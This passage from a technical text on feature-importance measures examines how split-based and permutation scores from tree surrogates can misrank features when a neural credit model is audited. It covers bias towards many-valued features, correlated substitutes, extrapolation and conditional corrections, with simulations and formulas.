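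Suppose a single cut on a useless feature has a 5 percent chance of looking useful. If ten cuts were independent, the chance of at least one looking useful would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. But neighbouring cuts are not independent. Moving a cut from 30,000 to 31,000 regroups only the few applicants in between, so usually both cuts look useful or neither does. The chance for ten cuts on one feature is therefore between 5 and 40 percent.

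Categories without a natural order, such as occupations, allow even more cuts, because the tree can put any set of them on one side. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, point out that two categories allow one cut and four allow seven. By the same rule, ten allow 511 and twenty allow 524,287.

The algorithm picks the cut that happens to give the largest gain on the training cases and adds that gain to the feature's score, even though the same cut would on average give no gain on new applicants. Zhou and Hooker compare this to judging a model by its error on the data used to train it.

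### Experiments with features that have no effect

Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, no feature was related to the outcome, so a fair measure would have given all five about the same average score. Over 1,000 runs, average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the second experiment, the two-category feature changed the chance of a "yes" from 30 to 70 percent. Gini importance still failed to identify it as important, and the feature's average score was only slightly higher than when it had no effect.

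Zhou and Hooker repeated the design with 1,000 cases and forests of 100 trees, each with at most five levels of splits. All five useless features scored above zero and fell into a clear order. With a numerical outcome, the continuous feature usually came first, followed by the categorical ones from most categories to fewest. A reader who saw only this ranking would have no reason to suspect that the features were useless.

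They then gave the two-category feature a gradually stronger effect to see when it would rank first. With a yes-or-no outcome, its correlation with the outcome had to exceed about 0.2. With a numerical outcome, it had to shift the average outcome by more than 0.6 standard deviations of the noise, explaining about 8 percent of the variance. The four useless features kept their order below it.

The same thing happened with real data. Zhou and Hooker trained a forest on 5,000 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, after adding a column of random numbers. Split-based importance ranked the random column third. A survey weight, which records how many people each respondent stands for, also ranked in the top three but came last under a corrected score. In the Boston housing data, where nearly all the features are continuous, the random column ranked above only a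 few weak features. Surrogates for credit models are more at risk of this bias, because the features in credit data typically range from yes-or-no answers to exact amounts of money.

### Lucky choices or overestimated gains

Strobl and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the choice of splits, because features with more possible cuts are chosen more often by chance. They add that bootstrap sampling, which draws each tree's cases with replacement, worsens the bias because repeated cases exaggerate chance associations. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Random Forests*, Louppe (2014) argues that the choice of splits worsens the bias but does not cause it. He reran their simulation with trees that picked the feature for each split at random, and the many-valued features still scored higher. He attributes this to gains being overestimated when they are calculated from small groups of cases.

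He gives a formula for the size of this error when a split separates all k categories at once. With a yes-or-no outcome, N cases and no real connection between the feature and the outcome, the information gain averages about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, although the true value is zero. For 120 cases, this is 0.114 bits for twenty categories and 0.006 for two. The feature with twenty categories therefore appears nineteen times as informative as the one with two, even though neither split was chosen as the best of several.

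A similar calculation works for ordinary two-way splits. If the outcome is pure noise with variance σ² and the cut is chosen without looking at the outcome, the chance difference between the two groups adds σ²/n to the feature's score on average, however many cases reach the split. A useless feature's score therefore grows with the number of times the tree can split on it. The tree can split on a yes-or-no feature only once on any path from the top of the tree to a leaf, but it can split on a continuous feature repeatedly.

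If overestimated gains are the problem, stopping the trees before the groups become small should help. This worked well in Louppe's simulation with randomly chosen features. When trees had a single split, an informative two-category feature with a weak effect scored nearly six times as high as the useless ones, but in deep trees the useless ones overtook it. But in forests that chose the best feature, even shallow trees kept much of the bias. The informative feature could be identified with confidence only in trees with one or two levels, and only when its effect was strong. The forests in which Zhou and Hooker found an ordered ranking of useless features also had at most five levels. So the choice of splits seems to matter a good deal in the forests and boosted trees that analysts use, even if Louppe is right that it isn't the original cause.

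### How correlated features divide the credit

Correlated features cause a different error, because splitting on a substitute for a feature the network uses produces a real gain. In the running example, suppose a forest considers one randomly chosen feature at each split, so half the trees split first on x2, which the network ignores. This first split removes 52 percent of the variance, so x2 receives at least 26 percent of the credit across the forest, regardless of the lower splits. The gain would be just as large on new cases, because x2 predicts x1.

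Adding copies of a feature can also lower its score. Louppe added copies of the most important input to a task of recognising digits on an LED display. The input's score fell with each copy, and after five it was the lowest of all, although the input was just as informative as before. If a lender records income as salary, household income and average monthly deposits, each could rank low even when the network depends heavily on income.

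Findings on correlated features can look contradictory. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that trees are more likely to split on correlated features, and Scornet found that these features receive higher scores than independent ones. Agarwal and colleagues found almost the reverse in a simulation with 250 cases and 100 features. Fifty of the features were correlated with each other, and six of those drove the outcome. The other fifty were independent noise. When the correlation was high and the six explained only 10 percent of the variance, split-based importance ranked the independent noise above them.

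Both can be true. A useless feature that tracks a useful one has predictive power, so it should score higher than an unrelated feature when the signal is strong. When the signal is weak, most of the score comes from chance gains, which depend on how many splits a feature gets. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correlated features compete for splits because they make similar ones, while independent features don't.

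Boosting can give nearly all the credit to one feature instead. If the data contain both monthly and annual income, and annual income is always twelve times monthly income, every split on one has an equivalent split on the other. If the software always breaks ties in favour of the same column, that column gets all the credit the two would share and the other gets zero, even if the network uses both. Weaker correlations don't necessarily have this effect. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and the network uses them equally, trees that have fitted part of the effect of x1 leave an error more closely related to x2, so the next trees would split on x2.

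Reporting a total for each group of correlated features avoids dividing credit arbitrarily among them. Scornet derives such totals for groups that are independent of each other and do not interact. In the running example, x1 and x2 together always receive all the credit, however the trees divide it, and a ranking by group totals does not indicate which of them the network uses.

### Corrections and their measured effects

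One correction is to measure the gains on cases that were not used to choose the splits. In a random forest, these can be each tree's *out-of-bag* cases, the roughly one third left out when the tree was trained. But the analyst must also keep the group averages from training. If the analyst recalculates the averages from the new cases, they will again differ by chance and the gain will again be positive.

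For numerical outputs, Zhou and Hooker's correction adds a split's usual training gain to the drop in error on held-out cases when the training averages serve as predictions. Both gains are positive when the split is real. If the split reflects only chance, its averages fit the held-out cases worse than a single average would, and the expected increase in error exactly cancels the training gain. Zhou and Hooker prove that a feature with no connection to the output anywhere in the tree gets an average score of zero.

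Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, derive a similar correction, MDI-oob, in a different way. They show that a feature's score in a tree equals the average, over the training cases, of the actual output times the adjustment that the feature's splits make to the tree's prediction. MDI-oob averages over the out-of-bag cases instead. They also prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the total score of useless, independent features is at most proportional to the depth of the trees divided by the smallest leaf size, so larger leaves partly correct the bias by themselves.

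Strobl and colleagues change how the trees grow. Their method first chooses a feature with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories, and only then looks for the best cut. It also draws each tree's cases without replacement. The researchers ranked features by shuffling their values rather than by split gains. When the two-category feature moved the chance of a "yes" from 40 to 60 percent, an ordinary forest ranked it first in 41 percent of runs, and the modified forest did so in 73 percent.

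Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, add a shuffled copy of each feature, which has the same values but no connection with the output. Whenever the forest splits on a copy, they subtract the gain from the original feature's score. In simulations with useless features, the corrected scores centred on zero regardless of the number of categories. On a dataset with 7,129 genes, growing the forest and scoring the features took 3.9 seconds, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary score and 46.8 for permutation importance. Splitting on shuffled copies can make the forest less accurate, so Nembrini and colleagues recommend growing a separate forest for prediction. An analyst who does this with a surrogate should measure the fidelity of both forests.

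Two difficult tests show how large the improvements can be. Li and colleagues simulated 50 features with between 2 and 51 values each. Only five were relevant, and those had few values. They report the chance that a relevant feature ranks above a useless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zhou and Hooker used ten features and report the average rank of the only informative one, which had two values. The figures below are for yes-or-no outcomes.

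| Correction | Measure | Ordinary score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves of at least 100 cases instead of 1 | Chance of correct order | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Out-of-bag gains with new group averages | Chance of correct order | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| MDI-oob | Chance of correct order | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Zhou and Hooker's held-out correction | Average rank, 1 is best | 10.00 | 1.69 |
| Split selection by statistical test | Average rank, 1 is best | 10.00 | 1.88 |
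| Subtracting the gain of a shuffled copy | Average rank, 1 is best | 10.00 | 1.93 |

In the second test, the ordinary score ranked the only informative feature last in all 100 runs. In both tests, the ordinary ranking was much worse than a random one.

Agarwal and colleagues go further and refit the trees. Their method, MDI+, is based on the result that a split score is a training R². It has four steps for each tree.

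1. Turn every split into a column that shows whether a case went left, went right or never reached the split, and add the original features as further columns.
2. Fit a linear model to all the columns, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
3. Predict each case from one feature's columns alone, using weights estimated without that case.
4. Score these predictions by R² or another measure of accuracy.

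In simulations based on real feature tables, MDI+ often improved the ranking by more than 10 percent over the next best method. In the test with 50 correlated features, it also ranked the six that affected the outcome above all others. The remaining correlated features still ranked above the independent noise features, although neither group affected the outcome.

The inventors of these methods ran most of the tests. A similar pattern may affect results in the neighbouring field of filter feature selection, which screens features before a model is trained. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 papers from that field and found that new methods beat every rival on 78 percent of datasets on average. They suspect that the choice of datasets and rivals contributes to this. The held-out corrections have somewhat better support, because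 Li and colleagues tested Zhou and Hooker's score against their own and found the two about equally good.

All of these corrections would still give x2 credit in the running example, because they remove gains that don't reappear on new cases, and the gain from splitting on x2 does reappear. Nembrini and colleagues say their score still needs testing with correlated features, and Li and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

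### When the target has no noise

These studies used real or simulated outcomes, which can differ between two cases with the same features. Fully grown trees fit the training outcomes exactly, so their scores add up to the variance of the signal plus the variance of this noise. In splits deep in the tree, the noise variance is added to the scores of whatever features those splits use. A network's outputs don't contain this noise, which should remove part of the bias.

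Useless features can produce gains by chance even when the outputs contain no noise. In the small tree, the four low-income applicants have outputs of 10, 10, 14 and 14. Loan length accounts for the whole difference, but a forest may not have loan length available at this split. A useless continuous feature has a one-in-three chance of ordering the four so that a single cut separates the pairs perfectly, while a useless yes-or-no feature, with even odds for each answer, has a one-in-eight chance. When a split is scored on a feature that the network ignores, the effects of all the other features act like noise, so the pull towards many-valued features remains. The pull fades quickly as groups grow. With twenty applicants, ten with each output, the continuous feature's chance of a perfect cut falls to about 1 in 92,000.

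A simplified forest gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let the network's output rise in a straight line with one of nine independent features, whose values are spread evenly over a range. The forest considers three random features at each split, so the useful one is missing two-thirds of the time. Suppose each split simply halves its group, and uses the useful feature whenever it can. Each split on the useful feature cuts the variance in its group to a quarter. Each split on a useless feature leaves the variance about the same but adds, on average, that variance divided by n to the feature's score. In fully grown trees, the eight useless features together then receive these shares of the total importance:

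| Training cases | Real outcomes, half of their variance noise | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 37% | 7% |
| 131,072 | 34% | 1% |

A real forest searches for the best cut, so its figures would be higher. With noisy outcomes, the useless features keep about a third of the credit even as data is added, because the trees keep splitting until they have fitted the noise. With a network's outputs, more data shrinks the useless features' share towards zero, and the analyst can have the network label as many cases as needed. Making every feature available at each split should reduce the bias further.

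This advantage depends on the surrogate receiving every feature that the network uses. If one is missing, as with the essay-scoring forests described earlier, its effect on the output acts as noise for the surrogate, and the middle column of the table becomes the better guide.

The credit that goes to correlated features does not shrink. In the running example, x2 still gets at least 26 percent with a noise-free target and unlimited data. Another distortion also remains in Louppe's worked example, where a three-valued and a two-valued feature each determine a noise-free output exactly. Trees that choose their cuts at random favour the feature with fewer values, scoring it 0.541 and the three-valued one 0.375, because some cuts on the three-valued feature miss the boundary that matters. Trees that search for the best cut score the two equally.

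These conclusions about noise-free targets come from calculation, not experiment. The simulations by Strobl, Zhou, Li, Nembrini, Agarwal and their colleagues all included noise, so they do not test how much bias remains when a surrogate copies a network. The simulations probably also overstate how much the corrections would help. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, found the largest improvements where the signal was weakest.

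An analyst can measure the remaining bias by adding random columns to the surrogate's training data, as Zhou and Hooker did with the census records. The network never receives these columns, so any importance the surrogate gives them is an error. It is better to add several columns and match their numbers of distinct values to those of the real features, because a random yes-or-no column reveals little about the bias towards exact incomes. If a real feature scores no higher than random columns with a similar number of distinct values, its rank is no evidence that the network uses it. A score well above theirs rules out luck but not substitution, because the random columns, unlike x2, are unrelated to everything the network uses.

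## Scores from shuffling a feature when features are correlated

Permutation importance is the rise in error when the analyst shuffles a feature's values. It depends only on the trees' outputs, not on how the algorithm built them, which removes most of the bias towards features with many distinct values. But shuffling also makes the surrogate predict for combinations of values missing from its training data, and when features are correlated, these predictions can determine the ranking.

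### The formula and the target it needs

Breiman, in *Random Forests*, introduced the score in 2001 for forests that predict classes. His procedure shuffles one feature among each tree's out-of-bag cases and sends those cases down the tree again. The feature's importance is the percentage rise in the forest's misclassification rate. For a surrogate g that copies a network f with numerical outputs, the same idea gives

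$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(f(x_i)-g(x_i^{\pi,j})\right)^2-\left(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\right)^2\right]$$

Here x_i is the i-th case, and the superscript π,j marks the same case after shuffling replaces its value of feature j with another case's. Both terms compare the surrogate's output with f(x_i), the network's output on the original case.

Breiman's version uses the real outcome in place of f(x_i). An analyst who passes the real outcomes to the software by mistake will get a plausible ranking, but it will show how much each feature helps the surrogate predict those outcomes rather than the network's outputs. In the bank example, actual losses are unrelated to loan length. Shuffling loan length changes the surrogate's predictions but doesn't make them less accurate, on average, as estimates of the losses, so loan length scores zero. Yet the network raises its estimate by 0.7 points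 for each standard deviation of loan length. With a perfect surrogate measured against the network's outputs, income would score 2 and loan length 0.98.

Breiman also found that a feature can score high yet add little when it overlaps with another. In a diabetes dataset, the eighth feature had the second-highest score. A forest that used only the top feature had an error of 29.7 percent. Adding the eighth feature reduced this only to 29.4 percent, while adding the sixth instead, which had scored lower, reduced it to 26.4 percent. To explain this, Breiman considered two identical features. A forest picks each of them about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount. A forest surrogate would therefore give both features the same score even if the network used only one.

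### Many-valued features

Nembrini and colleagues write that permutation importance does not have the bias towards features with many possible splits. This is true of the average score. Strobl and colleagues found in their experiment with five useless features that all five permutation scores averaged close to zero, however many categories the features had. But the score for the feature with twenty categories varied most from run to run. Trees split on such a feature more often and nearer the top, so shuffling it sends more cases down different branches, and the error can rise or fall further by chance.

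An analyst usually sees only one run. When the two-category feature had a weak effect, moving the chance of a "yes" from 45 to 55 percent, an ordinary forest ranked it first in 19 percent of runs, about as often as picking one of the five features at random would. With the strongest effect that Strobl and colleagues tried, the forest ranked it first in 93 percent of runs.

*Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* (Ramosaj and Pauly, 2019) proves that the average score is correct under certain conditions. Under those conditions, a useless feature scores exactly zero on average at any sample size. As the data grow, a useful feature's score approaches the mean squared change in the true function when that feature alone takes a value from another case. For a surrogate, the true function is the network, so the forest's scores would approach the network's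 own prediction-change scores, which would be ideal for an audit.

The proof makes several fairly mild assumptions: at least one feature matters, the function is bounded, the forest approaches the function as the data grow, each tree's sample is drawn without replacement, and the shuffle leaves no case with its own value. It also assumes that the features are independent, which is rarely true of credit data. The theorem is for noisy outcomes, but a network's outputs have no noise, which should only make them easier for the forest to fit.

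Some analysts add a random-noise feature for comparison. *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) uses permutation importance to avoid the bias towards features with many values, then divides each feature's score by the noise feature's score. It treats a ratio above 1 as evidence of real predictive power. But Ramosaj and Pauly's result implies that a noise feature's out-of-bag score averages zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any ratio. It is safer to compare each feature's score with the spread of scores across several random columns.

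R's *randomForest* package divides each score by its standard error by default, which causes another problem. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues found that these scaled scores grew with the number of trees and were biased when features were correlated, even when no feature had any effect. In that case, the unscaled scores had negligible bias.

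### Where the shuffled cases fall

In the running example, x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.9 in about 4 percent of real cases. Shuffling either feature raises that share to about 52 percent. So about half the shuffled cases used to compute the score are of a kind that was rare in the surrogate's training data.

Some of these cases are impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that receives both sex and pregnancy status, where shuffling pregnancy status creates pregnant men. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes the same problem with a feature that measures the density of a telescope image. The density is calculated from the image's brightness, width and length, so shuffling any one of the four produces records in which the density doesn't match the other three values.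 The same problem would occur in a lender's data that included income, debts and the ratio between them.

The surrogate still produces an output for every such case. In the running example, a case might have x1 and x2 both at −1.5 before the shuffle changes x2 to 1.5. The network's output stays at −1.5. A tree that splits first on x1 groups the case with others that have low x1 and predicts something close to −1.5. A tree that splits first on x2 groups it with cases that have high x2. Nearly all the training cases with x2 near 1.5 have an x1 between about 0.5 and 2.2, so even if the tree later splits on x1, it may be unable to predict anything lower than 0.5. The forest averages the predictions of both kinds of tree, so its output rises although the network's does not. This rise adds to the importance score for x2.

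Hooker and Mentch tested almost exactly this case. They generated 200 points in which the outcome was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They then fitted a random forest, and repeated the experiment 100 times. In regions with data, the forest's output depended on x1 and hardly at all on x2. Away from the data, it depended on both, and x2's importance score was inflated.

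This is close to a worst case for the forest. With two features, R's *randomForest* package by default picks the feature for each split at random. As shown earlier, if both features were available at every split, the surrogate would use almost only x1, and shuffling x2 would change little. Nicodemus and colleagues found the same tendency with twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. One of the four had no effect of its own but still scored above the uncorrelated features with no effect. As the number of features available at each split rose from one to eight, the ranking of the correlated features by score came closer to their ranking by true coefficient.

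Hooker and Mentch found a different problem when they trained 100 neural networks on the same kind of data. The networks' outputs differed from each other much more away from the data than within it. Such errors can cancel out in the average output, but not in the score, which squares them.

An analyst can check how far a surrogate is extrapolating. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) measures the average distance between each shuffled case and the training cases in the same leaves. It compares this with the distance after shuffling an added random feature that is independent of everything else. In simulations with eight features and 500 cases, the test clearly flagged two features with a correlation of 0.75 and did not flag the six independent ones. It also flagged two uncorrelated features that depended on each other because they were the sine and cosine of the same angle.

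The test worked poorly with many features and few cases, because all distances become similar. It also does not show how wrong a flagged score is. For a surrogate, we can check this directly by measuring fidelity on the shuffled cases.

### Ten features with known coefficients

To find out whether this changes rankings, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome with known coefficients:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}$$

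Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All were independent except x1 and x2, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. In each simulation, the researchers generated 2,000 cases and fitted a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear model. They ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks across simulations.

With no correlation, all three models ranked the features by the size of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking stayed the same, but the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, even though all five have a coefficient of 1. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient.

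The first of these errors could be small, because the five features are tied and a slight change in their scores is enough to separate them. The second must be larger, because the correct scores of features with the same spread are proportional to the squares of their coefficients. The score for x1 therefore has to rise by at least 44 percent to overtake the score for x9.

A theorem explains why the linear model did well. If a linear model is fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of feature j, averaged over cases, is

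$$E[I_j] = 2\hat\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

where β̂_j is the fitted coefficient. Shuffling changes each prediction by the coefficient times the change in the feature, and the average squared difference between two randomly chosen values is twice the variance. The rise in error also contains a term that multiplies this change by the model's original error. Least squares makes the original errors uncorrelated with every feature, so on average this term disappears.

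The formula does not include correlations between features. Hooker and Mentch conclude that shuffling misleads only when a flexible model and correlated features occur together. In the running example, a linear surrogate fitted to the network by least squares would have coefficients of 1 and 0, giving the correct scores of 2 and 0. A linear surrogate helps only when the network is itself close to linear, and in that case there may be little need for a tree-based surrogate.

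Extrapolation is only part of the reason the forest overrated both x1 and x2, since both have real effects. Hooker and Mentch add that the two features together carry a stronger signal than any other single feature. A split on x1 also captures most of the effect of x2, so the forest splits on this pair more often and reproduces its effects more completely. It tends to flatten the effects of the independent features, especially near the ends of their ranges.

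How the software computes the score can make this worse. For example, if a network outputs x1 + x2, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the network's own permutation score is 2 for each feature. In an extreme forest where half the trees use only x1 and the other half only x2, each tree does best by giving its one feature a weight of 1.9, to make up for the missing one. Shuffling that feature then raises the tree's error by 7.22. Each feature's average score over all the trees is 3.61, nearly twice the correct value. If the analyst instead averages the trees' predictions before measuring the error, each feature scores 1.99.

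The out-of-bag scores in Hooker and Mentch's study are calculated tree by tree, and in small samples they overrated the correlated pair the most. Scores for the whole forest also overrated the pair, so changing the calculation would not have fully solved the problem. It still seems sensible to score a surrogate as a whole on fresh cases, because the ranking is supposed to describe the whole surrogate.

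More data also reduced the excess importance in a further simulation, where Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In large samples, the excess disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong. Counting from the least important feature, the pair should have had an average rank of 4, but under strong correlation it never fell below 5. An analyst who labels more cases with the network can expect a similar improvement, but if the new cases are like the existing ones, few will have a high x1 and a low x2.

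Hooker and Mentch later revised the paper with Siyu Zhou. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), whose subtitle states that variable importance "requires at least one more model", proposes alternatives including refitting the model without the feature and restricting the shuffle to plausible values.

### The 2026 rerun

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation in MATLAB, with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. The forest again gave the correlated pair too much importance. But the network's and the linear model's scores for x1 and x2 stayed close to their values without the correlation.

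The quality of the fit probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. On new data, the network in the rerun had an R² of about 0.99 and a mean squared error of about 0.01, which is also the variance of the simulation's noise, so the network had learned nearly everything it could. Since the true function is a weighted sum, a network that learns it this well and extends it smoothly beyond the data will also be accurate there. The forest had an R² of 0.85 and a mean squared error of 0.12, about twelve times the noise variance.

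The software may matter too. By default, MATLAB's *fitnet* function sets some cases aside and stops training when the error on them stops falling, which tends to keep a network smooth. R's *nnet*, which Hooker and Mentch used, does not stop this way or penalise large weights by default, so its networks could vary more in regions without data. Neither study tested this explanation.

Borgonovo and colleagues count the network's scores as wrong because they want to measure each feature's unique contribution. Their correct score for x1 falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. But the coefficient of x1 is 1 in both cases, so the correct score for functional reliance remains 0.167. By that standard, the network's score was about right and only the forest's was wrong.

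Borgonovo and colleagues also analysed the Boston housing data, which has 506 districts and 13 features. Extrapolation seemed to affect the network more than the forest. The network's two most important features were access to highways and the property tax rate. Its score for highway access was about four times as high with an unrestricted shuffle as with one restricted to plausible values. The forest's scores changed much less, although the paper describes the overall effect of extrapolation as low for both models.

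The fourfold difference need not come from extrapolation. Highway access and the tax rate have a correlation of about 0.91 in this dataset. If the network's prediction were a linear function of these features, restricting the shuffle would reduce their scores nearly sixfold, even if the network extrapolated perfectly. The forest relied mainly on the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents, which are much less correlated with each other. This may be why restricting the shuffle affected the forest less.

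The clearest sign of extrapolation came from a third model, a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features. It had the best fit of the three, with an R² of 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its mean squared error by about 220. House prices in the data have a variance of 84, so after the shuffle the model did far worse than guessing the mean price for every house. Calculating SHAP values also mixes feature values from different cases. When the researchers did this for the same model, one prediction for a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars was about minus one million.

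A random forest could not make that error, because each of its outputs is an average of outputs in the training data. This limits how large its errors can be far from the data, but its predictions there can still depend on the wrong feature. A network or a regression has no such limit, but it may be correct far from any data if it has learned a simple function well. Which model's scores are distorted more by shuffling therefore depends on the function, the fit and the features, and neither study supports a general rule.

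### Off-data output from the network and from the surrogate

Critics of shuffling usually want to use a model to learn about the world, so its outputs on impossible cases are worthless to them. An auditor, however, wants to learn about the network itself. If the network gives a pregnant man a high risk score, that is a fact about the network, because its formula applies to that input as it does to any other. This fact may not matter in practice if the network never receives such an input.

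But rare inputs do sometimes arrive, and the network's response to them then affects real decisions. An applicant with a low income may have a very high credit limit because of a data error, a recent job loss or an attempt to deceive the lender. The correlations among applicants can also shift after a recession or a change in marketing, making once-rare combinations common.

The surrogate's output on the same input does not have this status, because nobody uses the surrogate to make decisions and, in a region without training cases, its output depends on which feature its trees happened to split on first. If the surrogate responds to a shuffled feature there and the network does not, the response is an artefact of the trees.

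In the running example, an analyst can calculate the scores exactly from the formula at the start of this section, using the network's output as the target. The surrogates are the two from the earlier discussion of fidelity, with R² values of 0.95 and 0.81 on real cases.

| Model that the analyst scores | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target network, x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Blended surrogate, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
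| Surrogate using only x2, 0.9x2 | 0 | 1.62 |

The blended surrogate starts with a mean squared error of 0.05. Shuffling x1 raises this to 0.60, and shuffling x2 raises it to 0.50. The order is still correct, but x2, which the network ignores, gets 45 percent of the total importance. The surrogate that uses only x2 ranks the features in the wrong order.

The table also shows why warnings about correlated features seem to contradict each other. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) warns that shuffling can underestimate the importance of correlated features, because the model can get similar information from the unshuffled partner. This happens to x1 in the blended surrogate, where it scores 0.55 instead of 2. Hooker and Mentch warn of overestimation, which happens to x2. A surrogate that divides its weight between a feature the network uses and a substitute can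 underrate the first and overrate the second at the same time.

### Experiments with other yardsticks

One experiment seems to show that random forests cope well with correlation. In *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from each of a set of known functions of four features and trained a random forest on them, much as an analyst would fit a surrogate. In the tests where the first two features were perfectly correlated, the permutation and split-based scores both stayed close to the correct values. They were closer than the SHAP scores when the function also included an interaction.

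The correct values in that experiment were Shapley values. When used to divide up the variance of an output, Shapley values give equal shares to two features that carry exactly the same information, whatever their coefficients. A forest that chooses between the two at random also gives them roughly equal credit. The agreement is therefore good evidence that forests share credit between duplicates, which is a drawback for finding out which duplicate the network uses.

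A 2026 experiment by two Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They described it in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog where staff give their own views rather than the Bank's. They simulated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and had mostly weak correlations in the other, with a median strength of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit data.

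They trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset, and ranked the features by four methods, including permutation importance and SHAP. They compared each ranking with the order of the true coefficients, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order. Over 500 runs, agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the agreement was negative. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest coefficients dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

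This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to learn from a model what drives defaults. It is weaker evidence about what a network relies on, because the methods were judged against the formula that generated the data. If a network learned to use a correlated substitute instead of the true driver, a method that correctly reported this would score lower.

Hooker and Mentch's theorem also makes the result harder to interpret. With 50,000 rows and weak correlations, a linear regression should recover the true coefficients almost exactly unless the noise is very large. Its permutation scores should then rank the features correctly, provided they all have the same spread. If agreement also fell sharply for the linear regression, noise or unequal spreads would be a more likely cause than extrapolation.

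To adapt the experiment to surrogates, researchers could use the network's outputs as the target and compare the surrogate's scores with the network's own. This would need no new data and would show directly how much of the disagreement comes from the trees.

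## Conditional corrections and the question each one answers

Ordinary shuffling can give a low-income applicant the credit limit of a very high earner. *Conditional importance* avoids this by drawing each replacement value only from those plausible given the applicant's other features. This removes most of the extrapolation, because the surrogate now predicts for cases that resemble its training data. But the score now measures a feature's unique contribution rather than functional reliance, because a plausible replacement can hardly differ from the original when the other features almost determine the feature's value.

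### Conditional scores in the running example

In the running example, x1 equals 0.9x2 plus an independent remainder with variance 0.19. A conditional replacement for x1 keeps the 0.9x2 and draws a new remainder. The mean squared difference between two such remainders is 0.38, so the network's score for x1 falls from 2 under ordinary shuffling to 0.38. The table gives the same calculation for both surrogates. The error-based score compares the surrogate's new output with the network's original output, and the prediction-change score compares it with the surrogate's original output.

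| Model scored | Error-based, x1 | Error-based, x2 | Prediction change, x1 | Prediction change, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network, x1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Blended surrogate, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Surrogate using only x2, 0.9x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

With the error-based score, the blended surrogate no longer gives x2 any credit, although half its weight is on x2. To see why, write out the two squared errors and subtract. The new cases have the same distribution as the real ones, so the surrogate's squared outputs cancel on average. What remains is

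$$I_j = 2\,E\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(f(X),\,g(X)\mid X_{-j}\right)\right]$$

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j. The covariance measures how far the outputs of the network f and the surrogate g rise and fall together among cases that differ only in feature j. If the network ignores the feature, its output is the same for all these cases, and the score is zero however heavily the surrogate uses the feature. The prediction-change score does not involve the network's output, so it gives x1 and x2 0.095 each.

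The formula also explains the last row. The surrogate that uses only x2 gets a zero for x2, which is correct because the network ignores x2. It also gets a zero for x1, because its output does not change with x1. No choice of replacement values can fix the zero for x1, since the surrogate contains no information about how the network responds to x1 when x2 stays fixed. The analyst has to fit a different surrogate or test the network directly.

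An ignored feature can therefore score zero either because the replacement values have the right distribution or because the surrogate also ignores the feature. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) calls this double robustness, meaning that either a good conditional sampler or a good model is enough to detect features with no effect.

Conditional replacement also simplifies the earlier bound on prediction-change scores. The surrogate has the same error on the new cases as on real ones, so the square roots of the network's and surrogate's scores can differ by at most twice the surrogate's root-mean-square error on real data. Fidelity on real data is therefore enough to limit the error in the score, which was not true with unrestricted shuffling. The bound can still be too loose to determine a ranking. For the blended surrogate, it is 0.45, while the square root of each score is 0.31.

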